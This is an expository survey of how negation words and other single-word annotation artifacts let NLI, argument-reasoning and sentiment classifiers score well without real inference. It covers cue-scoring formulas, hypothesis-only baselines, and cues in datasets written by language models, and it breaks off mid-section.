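# Negation words and other single-word cues as decision rules in text classifiers

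## What a word cue is, and the tasks in which models use one

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers train classifiers on examples that people have labelled, then score them on further examples from the same collection. Sometimes a single word appears with one label much more often than with the others. A classifier can then score well by responding to that word, without doing the task the test was built to measure. Negation words ("not", "no", "never", "nobody", "nothing") are the best-known case.

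Word cues can get into a dataset through the habits of the people who write its sentences. In one example, a worker on a crowdsourcing site reads the photo caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and has to write three new sentences about the scene: one that must be true, one that might be true, and one that must be false. The worker writes, in that order, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, chose this set because each sentence shows a common habit. Writers drop details to make a sentence safely true, add a purpose to make it possible, and add a "not" to make it false. Someone who knew these habits could guess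 all three labels without seeing the caption.

### Three tasks

The caption exercise is an instance of natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. The bamboo sticks example comes from the Stanford corpus SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses for its 570,152 pairs. A successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), was built in much the same way but covers a wider range of genres.

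Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on a convention. If one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they conflict only if both are about the same boat, so Bowman and colleagues had workers describe a single scene throughout. The resulting labels are fairly reliable. When four more people labelled a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five votes agreed in 98% of cases, though all five agreed in only 58%. The bamboo-stick pair, for example, really is a contradiction. The word "not" is a problem because writers so often used it to create contradictions.

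The next task, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), tests whether a classifier can identify a warrant, the unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give the simple argument that you should take an umbrella because it is raining. A warrant for this argument is "it is bad to get wet". In ARCT, the classifier gets a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, and must choose the one that makes the reason support the claim. The wrong candidate would make the same reason support the opposite claim, as "it is good to get wet" does in the umbrella example.

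Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the 1,970 items from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Workers first wrote an assumption, or warrant, that would lead from the commenter's reason to the opposite claim. Other workers then changed the warrant as little as they could so that it supported the original claim. The two warrants are therefore close in wording but opposed in effect, and adding or removing a "not" is an obvious way to turn one into the other. Sometimes the wrong candidate contains the "not". One commenter argued that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, even though most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana", and the distractor is "milk is not marijuana".

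Sentiment classification, the simplest of the three tasks to state, is deciding whether a sentence from a film review is favourable or unfavourable. Negation matters here too, but it often does not affect the answer. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) counts a negation as important if removing it would change the correct answer. "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is unfavourable, but it would be favourable without the "not". Another reviewer, writing about Henry Kissinger, uses "don't" in an aside about his guilt and goes on to call the prospect of his trial great fun to watch. That review would still be favourable without the "don't". Among the 263 sentences with a negation in the validation part of SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, Hossain and colleagues judged 63% of the negations unimportant,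 counting prefixes such as "un-" as well as separate words.

### How training turns a language model into a classifier

Many of the classifiers in this literature start from BERT, a language model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model processes about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and learns to predict hidden words and to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. Pretraining needs no human labels and sets the values of 110 million parameters in the smaller version of BERT and 340 million in the larger.

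Fine-tuning comes next. For NLI, researchers join the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence and place a special marker at the front. The model computes a vector for every position in the sequence, and the vector at the front marker, *C*, serves as a summary of the whole input. The only new part is a matrix of weights, *W*, with one row for each label. Multiplying the two gives a score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

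*p* = softmax(*CW*ᵀ)

The loss on an example is −log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Training changes *W* and all the pretrained parameters to reduce the average loss. For sentiment, the second text is empty. For ARCT, Niven and Kao combined the claim and reason with one warrant at a time, scored each warrant, and took the one with the higher score. The model therefore scores each warrant without the other in the input, and a word that raises scores can do so in either warrant.

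Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not the pattern involves inference or argument and whether or not the people who built the test had it in mind. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the three NLI labels are equally common overall, but that 60% of hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and 20% have each of the other labels. A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of one third, for a loss of log 3, about 1.10. A model that has learned only those proportions lowers the average loss on the "not" examples to about 0.95 without using the premise. A model that also learned to relate the hypothesis to the premise could lower the loss much further, so a cue in the training data does not by itself prevent a model from learning more than the cue.

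### Cues and decision rules

A cue is a feature of the input, here usually one word, that predicts the label in a dataset better than chance. Because it is a property of the dataset, it can be found by counting, without a model. Gururangan and colleagues call a cue an annotation artifact when it results from how people wrote or labelled the examples. A decision rule is the pattern that a trained model uses to choose its answer, whatever the task was meant to require.

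An ordinary test score does not reliably show which decision rule a model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules would work, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same answers on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had used position. The paper calls a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on other data.

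An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to solve simple intellectual problems but was reacting to involuntary signals from its handler. Benjamin Heinzerling applied the name to ARCT in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019). He points out that learners are supposed to pick up patterns from data, and that a pattern is a shortcut only when it isn't the one the task was about. That distinction is much less clear for "not" than for position and shape, where anyone can tell the shortcut from the intended pattern.

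### Why "not" is a hard case

Negation changes what a sentence means, so a classifier that ignored it would not work properly. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare negation with a director's name in a film review. A sentence that calls a Spielberg film brilliant is still positive if another name replaces his. But in one NLI pair, the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". If a blank replaces the "not", a reader can't tell what the label should be.

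They describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change, in examples that have both the word and the label, if another fitting word replaces the original. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear, in examples that have neither, if the word is added. Both are low for the director's name. For "not" and the contradiction label, necessity is high and sufficiency is low, at least on average, meaning that the word is often part of the reason for the label but seldom the whole reason.

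A pair from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, shows how little the mere presence of the word settles:

- Premise: The three children are not holding plants.
- Hypothesis: The three children are not holding flowers.

"The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers," because all flowers are plants. If the two sentences are swapped, the label becomes neutral, because children without flowers might be holding ferns. If "not" is removed from both sentences, the entailment runs the other way, from holding flowers to holding plants. "Not" therefore affects which sentence entails the other, but the correct label is never contradiction in these examples.

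*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) draws the line differently from Joshi and colleagues. It argues that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With three balanced labels, each should have a probability of one third given any word. Even "amazing" in a film review fails this standard, because it is associated with praise. The paper attributes that association to how often reviewers use the word in different contexts, and argues that a competent reader knows negation or sarcasm can reverse it.

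Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested the proposal on an artificial grammar for reviews and found that a word can predict the label without affecting it, and vice versa. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although changing the dish would not change the verdict. If the positive reviews are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and the negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but changing either one flips it.

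The two positions are closer than they look, I think one can fairly say of them, because they concern different quantities.

Gardner and colleagues examine what a word predicts on its own, whereas Joshi and colleagues examine its effect within the full text. Joshi and colleagues object to reliance on "not" only when a model neglects other words that the answer depends on. Their standard is more workable for negation, because a model could meet Gardner and colleagues' standard on perfectly balanced data and still have to respond to every "not".

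### The data, the model, and what else the model uses

A dataset may contain a word cue, a classifier may use that cue, and the classifier may use nothing else. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

Counting words is enough to show that the data contain a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high with "never" as without it, and they note that this figure alone does not show whether BERT relies on the word. The partial-input test, in which researchers train and test a classifier on the hypothesis alone, also measures a property of the data. A score above chance shows that hypotheses carry information about their labels. But as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, a classifier trained without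 premises is a different model from one trained with them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% accuracy on SNLI from hypotheses alone and infers that any accuracy between chance and that level probably rests on spurious correlations. That may be true of a model trained on both sentences, but the score does not establish it.

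Showing that a model uses a cue requires changing the cue and measuring how that model's predictions change. Ravuru and Srivastava first check whether the model over-predicts the label associated with the cue on examples that contain the cue but have a different label. They then have a language model edit the cue out while keeping the correct answer the same, and measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label drops. Of the ten features they tested on MNLI, BERT depended on nine and the closely related RoBERTa on six. Both models had trained on the same data, so the cues in that data cannot explain the difference.

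Researchers can also plant a cue. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to a quarter of MNLI examples and arranged for 90% of those to be neutral, so they knew the shortcut in advance and knew that the marks should not affect predictions. A real "not" is harder to test because deleting it often changes the correct answer, so a changed prediction may be correct.

One way to test whether a model uses only the cue is to keep the cue and change the rest of the input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a weak or partial-input classifier had got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, one hypothesis described a girl riding her ox in a desert. Changing the premise's setting from a lush green field to the Sahara changed the label from contradiction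 to entailment. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got between 76% and 90% of the edited pairs right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when neutral pairs became entailments. A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its original answers and got nearly all the edited pairs wrong.

Elazar and colleagues got a more mixed result when they replaced the premise with a random one, which should make almost any pair neutral. Models trained on RTE, a small older inference dataset, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time, so they often kept answering "entailment" or "contradiction" when the premise was unrelated. Even a perfect score would not show that a model compares the sentences' meanings, since it could change its answer just because they share no words.

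Balanced datasets also test whether a model relies only on word cues. If each candidate cue occurs equally often with every label, a model that has only those cues to go on must fall to chance. BERT scored 77% on the original ARCT dataset and fell to chance on the balanced version. However, BERT used other cues besides "not". On the items BERT found easiest, Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and that it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues.

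## Counting words: how negation came to predict labels

To find word cues, a program counts how many examples of each label contain each word, and a formula turns those counts into a score for how strongly the word goes with the label. Papers differ in the formula they use, and a word can look like a strong cue under one and a weak cue under another. Take these invented counts for two words in a training set of 30,000 hypotheses:

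| Hypotheses | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| with "never" | 100 | 200 | 700 | 1,000 |
| with "nowhere" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| all | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

### Scoring a word

The simplest score is the conditional probability of the label given the word, which Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used:

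*p*(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

For "never" and contradiction this is 700/1,000, or 0.70, about twice the one third expected of a word unrelated to the labels. For "nowhere" it is 5/5, or 1.00, but five sentences are very little evidence that "nowhere" is the better cue. A word unrelated to the labels has a 1 in 243 chance of appearing in contradictions all five times, and a large dataset has thousands of rare words, so some will do so by luck. Poliak and colleagues set a low threshold, leaving out words with fewer than five occurrences. Their SNLI list for entailment included "opposing", which had a perfect score from exactly five.

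Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

For "never" and contradiction, the fraction is (700/30,000) / (1,000/30,000 × 1/3), or 2.1, and its natural logarithm is 0.74. A PMI of zero means that the label is equally common with and without the word. "Nowhere" gets log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value when three labels are equally common. The fraction equals the conditional probability divided by the label's overall share, so for any one label, PMI ranks words in the same order as conditional probability and has the same problem with rare words.

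They smoothed the counts by adding 100 to each before computing anything. The counts for "never" become 200, 300 and 800, so its smoothed probability of contradiction is 800/1,300, or 0.62, and its PMI falls slightly to 0.61. The counts for "nowhere" become 100, 100 and 105, so its probability drops to 0.34 and its PMI to 0.03, almost zero. Every label gets the same additions, so each label's overall share stays at one third. After smoothing, a word must occur hundreds of times to score well.

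The odds ratio compares sentences that contain the word with sentences that don't. The odds of contradiction are the number of contradictions divided by the number of other examples:

odds ratio = (odds with the word) / (odds without it) = (700/300) / (9,300/19,700) ≈ 4.9

An odds ratio can sound more dramatic than the probability behind it. For example, "4.9 times the odds" and "70% instead of a third" describe the same invented counts. If the labels are about equally common, the ratio of 2.86 that Ravuru and Srivastava reported for "never" in MultiNLI means that a little under 60% of the sentences with "never" are contradictions.

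### What a cue is worth

None of these scores gives the accuracy a classifier could get from the cue, because that also depends on how many examples the cue covers. Niven and Kao defined three measures for ARCT, where the classifier chooses between two candidate warrants. A word can help only if exactly one warrant contains it, so they define its applicability, α, as the number of items where this is true. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. Its coverage, ξ, is α divided by *n*, the total number of items.

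Now suppose that a classifier picks the warrant with the word wherever the word applies and guesses everywhere else. It gets πα items right in the first group and, on average, half of the remaining *n* − α. Dividing by *n* gives its expected accuracy:

accuracy = ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2

In an invented test of 1,000 items, "not" appears in exactly one of the two warrants in 600 items, and that warrant is correct in 390 of them. Coverage (ξ) is therefore 0.60 and productivity (π) is 0.65. The rule gets 390 items right by following the word and about 200 by guessing on the rest, for an accuracy of 59%. Accuracy can also be written as ½ + ξ(π − ½), so a word that is always right but applies to 2% of items adds one percentage point to chance, while a word that is right 65% of the time and applies to 60% of items adds nine. In ARCT the strongest single word was "not", which is common but far from always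 right.

A word with productivity below one half is also useful, because a classifier can learn to choose the warrant that lacks it. With three labels, a random guess is right a third of the time, so the gain over chance becomes ξ(π − ⅓).

This is the accuracy of a hypothetical rule, which a trained model may or may not follow.

### The words in SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues computed smoothed PMI for every word in the training hypotheses of both datasets. These were the top five words for each label, with the share of contradictions that contain each word in the last column:

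| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | nobody (0.1%), sleeping (3.2%), no (1.2%), tv (0.4%), cat (1.3%) |
| MultiNLI | some, yes, something, sometimes, various | also, because, popular, many, most | never (5.0%), no (7.6%), nothing (1.4%), any (4.1%), none (0.1%) |

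Negation is much more prominent in MultiNLI than in SNLI. Four of MultiNLI's five contradiction words are negation words, and the fifth, "any", often follows one ("didn't have any"). In SNLI, only "nobody" and "no" are negation words. The others come from the photographs. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably there because so many of the captions are about dogs. "Not" is the word people usually mention when they describe this problem, but it is in neither list because other words, though less common, are more unevenly distributed across the labels.

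Even these words are infrequent, as the paper points out. The MultiNLI figures for "never", "no", "nothing" and "none" add up to 14.1%, so at least 85% of the contradictions contain none of the four. The paper concludes that workers had many habits and that the cues vary accordingly. That would explain how classifiers that see only the hypothesis can label about two thirds of SNLI correctly even though each word covers only a small part of it.

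In December 2025 Christopher Román Jaimes published a newer count of SNLI in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. It covers bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, and handles rare words differently. A standard measure, local mutual information, multiplies the number of times the bigram and label occur together by log [*p*(label | bigram) / *p*(label)], which puts very common phrases near the top of the list. "In the" came first for contradiction because it occurs 33,127 times, although only 42% of those occurrences are in contradictions. When Jaimes replaced the count with its logarithm, "nobody is" moved to the top.

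In the SNLI training data, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times and "nobody has" 340 times, always in contradictions. "No one" occurs 733 times, 93% of them in contradictions. Five of the top 15 bigrams for contradiction contain a negation word. Most of the rest are about sleeping, cats or being at home, and "are sleeping" (94%) is as good a predictor as "is no". The other labels have cues just as strong. "Tall human" occurs 587 times, and 100% of those hypotheses, after rounding, are neutral.

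The two counts of "nobody" are hard to reconcile. SNLI's training set has about 183,000 contradictions, so 0.1% of them would be roughly 180 sentences, a tenth of what Jaimes found for "nobody is" alone. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because "nobody" headed the list. With 100 added to each count, a word with 180 occurrences would have scored well below "sleeping", which occurs in thousands of contradictions.

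Even at the higher figure, the cue adds little accuracy by itself. "Nobody is" predicts contradiction perfectly but appears in only about 0.3% of the training pairs, so a rule that answers "contradiction" whenever it appears, and guesses otherwise, gains about 0.2 percentage points over chance.

Jaimes also tested how far a model can depart from the counts. Language models rewrote the premises of examples containing the top bigrams to change the label, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. In the resulting test set of 468 original pairs and 468 rewritten ones, "nobody is" was a contradiction only half the time. As with Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, a classifier that used only the hypothesis could never get both versions right. ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT trained on ordinary SNLI, got both right in 63.5% of cases. Although "nobody is" had appeared 1,784 times in its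 training data, always with the same label, the model's answers on examples like these often depended on the premise. It still failed on more than a third of the cases, and the cues may well have caused some of those failures. After further training on a mix of rewritten and ordinary pairs, it got both versions right in 81.0% of cases, while its accuracy on the original SNLI validation set fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%.

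### Why writers reach for "nobody"

The instructions largely explain the counts. Bowman and colleagues asked each SNLI worker, who was not shown the photo, for a caption that was "definitely" a false description of it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) reproduces the MultiNLI prompt, in which workers are likewise told to write a sentence that is "definitely incorrect" about the situation. To be safe, a worker has to rule out any reading on which the new sentence might be true, and can do this in a few seconds by denying what the premise states. In an example from Jaimes, a caption about a boy in a large pool becomes "Nobody is in a pool".

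Poliak and colleagues add that the task neither guided workers towards less obvious contradictions nor rewarded them for writing one. In their own SNLI list for contradiction, three of the top ten words refer to sleep ("sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps") and four express absence ("Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty"). They see both groups as the result of much the same strategy. If the caption describes someone doing something, the quickest way to contradict it is to write that the person is asleep or that nobody is there.

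Some of the other cues probably came from the example in the SNLI instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". The possibly true one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the false one had the pets "sitting on a couch".

"Outdoors" and "animal" both became top words for entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" became typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. It can't have primed them to use negation, though, because its false sample has no negation word. Workers seem to have come up with "nobody" and "no" themselves, so a better example might have removed some of the entailment and neutral cues but not the negation cue.

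The source of the premises probably mattered as well. Williams and colleagues print six randomly chosen MultiNLI pairs, and both contradictions among them use negation. "Met my first girlfriend that way" is paired with "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", and a rambling telephone remark about something funny is paired with "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all". A neutral pair in the same sample also has a "not", saying that the money for emergency housing was "still not enough to solve the problem". Bowman and colleagues print five random SNLI pairs, and the two contradictions, "The man is sleeping" and "A man is driving down a lonely road", use no negation. These samples are tiny, but they fit the overall counts, in which "no" appears in 7.6% of MultiNLI contradictions and only 1.2% of those in SNLI. The reason may be that a photo caption describes an activity, which a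 writer can swap for another, while a line from a phone call or a government report often has no such obvious substitute.

### Datasets made in other ways

The link between negation and contradiction is older than SNLI. SICK, a 2014 dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs, includes many sentences made by altering existing ones according to rules. Its contradictions often differ by a single "not", as in "The man is stirring the sauce for the chicken" and "The man is not stirring the sauce for the chicken". In *Illinois-LH*, Lai and Hockenmaier (2014) gave a classifier only one feature, whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". It got 86.4% of the contradictions right, 85.4% of the neutral pairs and none of the entailments. One would expect this pattern from answering "contradiction" when there is a negation word and "neutral" otherwise. Their full system, with well over a hundred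 features, got only 77.0% of the contradictions right.

Lai and Hockenmaier were competing in a shared task and treated the negation feature as a useful part of their system. They removed "no", "not" and "nor" from the list of common words that the system ignored. A year later, Bowman and colleagues criticized SICK for spurious patterns that its partly automatic construction had introduced, and they had people write SNLI's hypotheses freely. Negation still predicted contradiction in SNLI, though it accounts for far fewer of the examples than in SICK.

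Deleting the contradictions that contain a negation word doesn't stop the word from predicting labels. If someone removed all 700 contradictions with "never" from the invented table at the start, the word would appear only in the 300 hypotheses that aren't contradictions, so it would perfectly rule out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues make this argument about "no" and suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

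Some ways of building a dataset do much of that balancing automatically. In DPR, a small dataset about pronouns, a program replaces the pronoun in a sentence with either the right noun or the wrong one. For example, "People raise dogs because they are obedient" yields one hypothesis in which dogs are obedient and one in which people are. The two hypotheses have nearly the same words but opposite labels. Poliak and colleagues found that a far smaller proportion of sentences in DPR than in SNLI contain at least one strongly label-specific word.

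Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) did something similar on a larger scale in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Their system merges a question and an answer into a statement, so that "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" become "Liz called Taylor". This statement is the hypothesis, and the passage the question was about is the premise. The hypothesis is entailed if the answer is correct, and not entailed if the answer is a wrong option from a multiple-choice test. Nobody has to write false sentences on request, and the question's words appear under both labels.

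They repeated the PMI analysis on 2,000 pairs made from questions about film plots, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. The top words for the non-entailed pairs were "all", "police", "york", "car" and "can", none of which is a negation word. Sentence length, which helps predict the label in SNLI, had little or no connection with the label here. The comparison is imperfect because the topic changed along with the method. These pairs also have only two labels, so contradictions are mixed in with neutral pairs, which would dilute any cue specific to contradiction. The labels are less clean too, since crowdworkers judged only about 80% of the statements made from wrong answers unlikely to be true.

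## Classifiers that see only part of the input

Word counts score each cue separately. The partial-input test measures how well all the cues in the hypotheses together predict the label, because a classifier without the premises has no other information to use.

### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the partial-input test into four steps:

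1. Choose the part of the input to keep. For NLI this is usually the hypothesis, and for ARCT it can be the two warrants.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

The new training is needed because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, if the premises were withheld from a model trained on full pairs, nobody could tell whether its answers reflected its usual decision rule or its reaction to an unfamiliar kind of input.

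The baseline is the majority-class score, the accuracy of giving every example the most common label. This is about one third with three equally common labels, but much higher when one label is far more common than the others.

Gururangan and colleagues ran the test with fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. MultiNLI has two test sets, one from the same genres as the training data and one from other genres. fastText scored 53.9% on the first and 52.3% on the second, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results. The small drop on unfamiliar genres suggests that writers' habits carry over from one kind of text to another.

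Negation words are more prominent in MultiNLI than in SNLI, yet a classifier that sees only the hypothesis predicts fewer labels correctly on MultiNLI. Much of the SNLI score must therefore come from other cues, such as the length of the hypothesis. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments.

### Easy and Hard examples

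Gururangan and colleagues then used fastText's answers to divide each test set. They called an example Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise, and Hard if it had not. Next they trained three of the best NLI models of the time on full pairs and scored them on each part. The strongest, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), got these results:

| Test set | All examples | Easy | Hard |
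| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, same genres | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis. The gap of about 20 points fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. A model that repeated fastText's answers would score 100% on the Easy examples and zero on the Hard ones. DIIN got 72.7% of SNLI's Hard examples right, so it usually chose the correct label even where fastText, which saw only the hypothesis, had chosen a wrong one. Part of the gap may also come from doubtful labels, because pairs that people disagree about are hard for any classifier to predict and so probably ended up in the Hard part more often.

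The split is useful for testing, but the paper advises against training only on the Hard examples. Many Easy examples involve real inference, such as the step from "dog" to "animal", and a model that never trained on them might not learn that inference.

### Ten datasets, four failures

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten inference datasets, using a neural network that turns the hypothesis into a single vector and classifies that vector. The scores are from the test sets, except for the MultiNLI scores, which are from the development set with the same genres as the training data.

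| Dataset | Examples | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 550,000 | written by workers | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | written by workers | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | templates about people and things in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | automatic word substitution | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | generated by programs | 57.3% | 62.6% |
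| SciTail | 25,000 | science questions and answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | 10,000 | sentences altered by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the majority-class score on six datasets and matched it on the other four, where it gave every example the same label. That makes sense for DPR, where each sentence yields two nearly identical hypotheses with opposite labels. But these four are also the smallest datasets in the study, so the classifier may have had too little data to find a cue.

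The results on SICK make that explanation more likely, because Lai and Hockenmaier's single negation feature had been enough to identify most of the dataset's contradictions. Their feature covered both sentences, so the comparison isn't exact, but many of those negation words were probably in the hypotheses. The hypothesis-only network still identified none of the contradictions, so a strong and well-documented negation cue had no effect on its score.

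A classifier can score above the majority class without relying on words like "nobody". FN+ has few such cues, but a program made its hypotheses by replacing words, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". In samples of the classifier's correct answers, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones, so the classifier had apparently learned to detect bad grammar.

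In SPR, the hypotheses state properties of the people and things in an event, for instance that some experts were sentient or that a campaign was sentient. A reader can guess without the premise that the first is true and the second false. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model given both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias because the classifier is using a regularity of the real world. The result still means that much of SPR does not test inference from a premise.

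### Hypotheses written by language models

People wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, but language models can now do this more cheaply. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models captions from SNLI and the instructions its workers had received. Each model wrote one true, one possibly true and one false sentence per caption, for a total of 133,629 training pairs. Proebsting and Poliak then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, BERT and Naive Bayes, on each model's sentences and on an SNLI sample of the same size. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs with each label and combines the counts as if the words were independent.

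| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

Careless writing doesn't explain these scores, because the dataset with the most reliable labels also had the strongest cues. When the researchers checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The cues in GPT-4's hypotheses also resembled those in the human workers' hypotheses. BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI's.

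In a fuller account, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak tested how few words a classifier needs. They ranked every word by a chi-squared test, which compares how often a word occurs under each label with how often it would if word and label were unrelated. They then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on only the top *n* words, for *n* from 1 to 50. With ten words, the classifiers scored above 60% on all three model-written datasets but barely beat the majority-class score on SNLI, which people wrote. The cues are therefore concentrated in fewer words in the model-written datasets than in SNLI.

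Those few words need not be negations. Proebsting and Poliak also listed, for each writer, the ten most frequent words that appear in contradictions at least 80% of the time. SNLI's list includes "Nobody" and "No", and Mistral's includes "not" and "no", but the lists for GPT-4 and Llama 2 contain no negation word. Mistral used "not" 8,068 times, 94% of them in contradictions, which comes to about one in six of its contradictions. GPT-4's most common way to contradict a caption was to put people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in its hypotheses, and about a third of its contradictions contain the word.

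Some of the other cue words came from the instructions. "Sitting" and "couch", both on Mistral's list for contradiction, appear in the instructions' example of a false sentence. Mistral's "not" and the workers' "nobody" can't have come from there.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the language models. SNLI had many writers, who were advised not to reuse sentences. Each model handled every caption as a separate request, without access to its earlier answers, even after it had used the swimming pool thousands of times. The study also used a single prompt and models from 2023.

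More recent dataset builders have tried to forbid the cues. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write inference pairs about Southeast Asian culture. The model could not make a contradiction just by adding "not" or "no", and it could not use "none", "all", "always" or "only" in neutral or contradictory hypotheses. After a pilot showed that other frequent words still predicted labels, they banned those words too. They then discarded or regenerated any pair that either a word-based classifier or a standard NLI model could label correctly, and only 2% of 23,712 candidates survived the first round.

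### Why a high score does not show that models ignore the premise

By 2018, researchers commonly inferred from hypothesis-only scores that NLI models were not doing inference. Srikanth and Rudinger object with a thought experiment about a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to use the giveaways if the teacher hides the premises, but might learn to do the task properly if the premises are visible.

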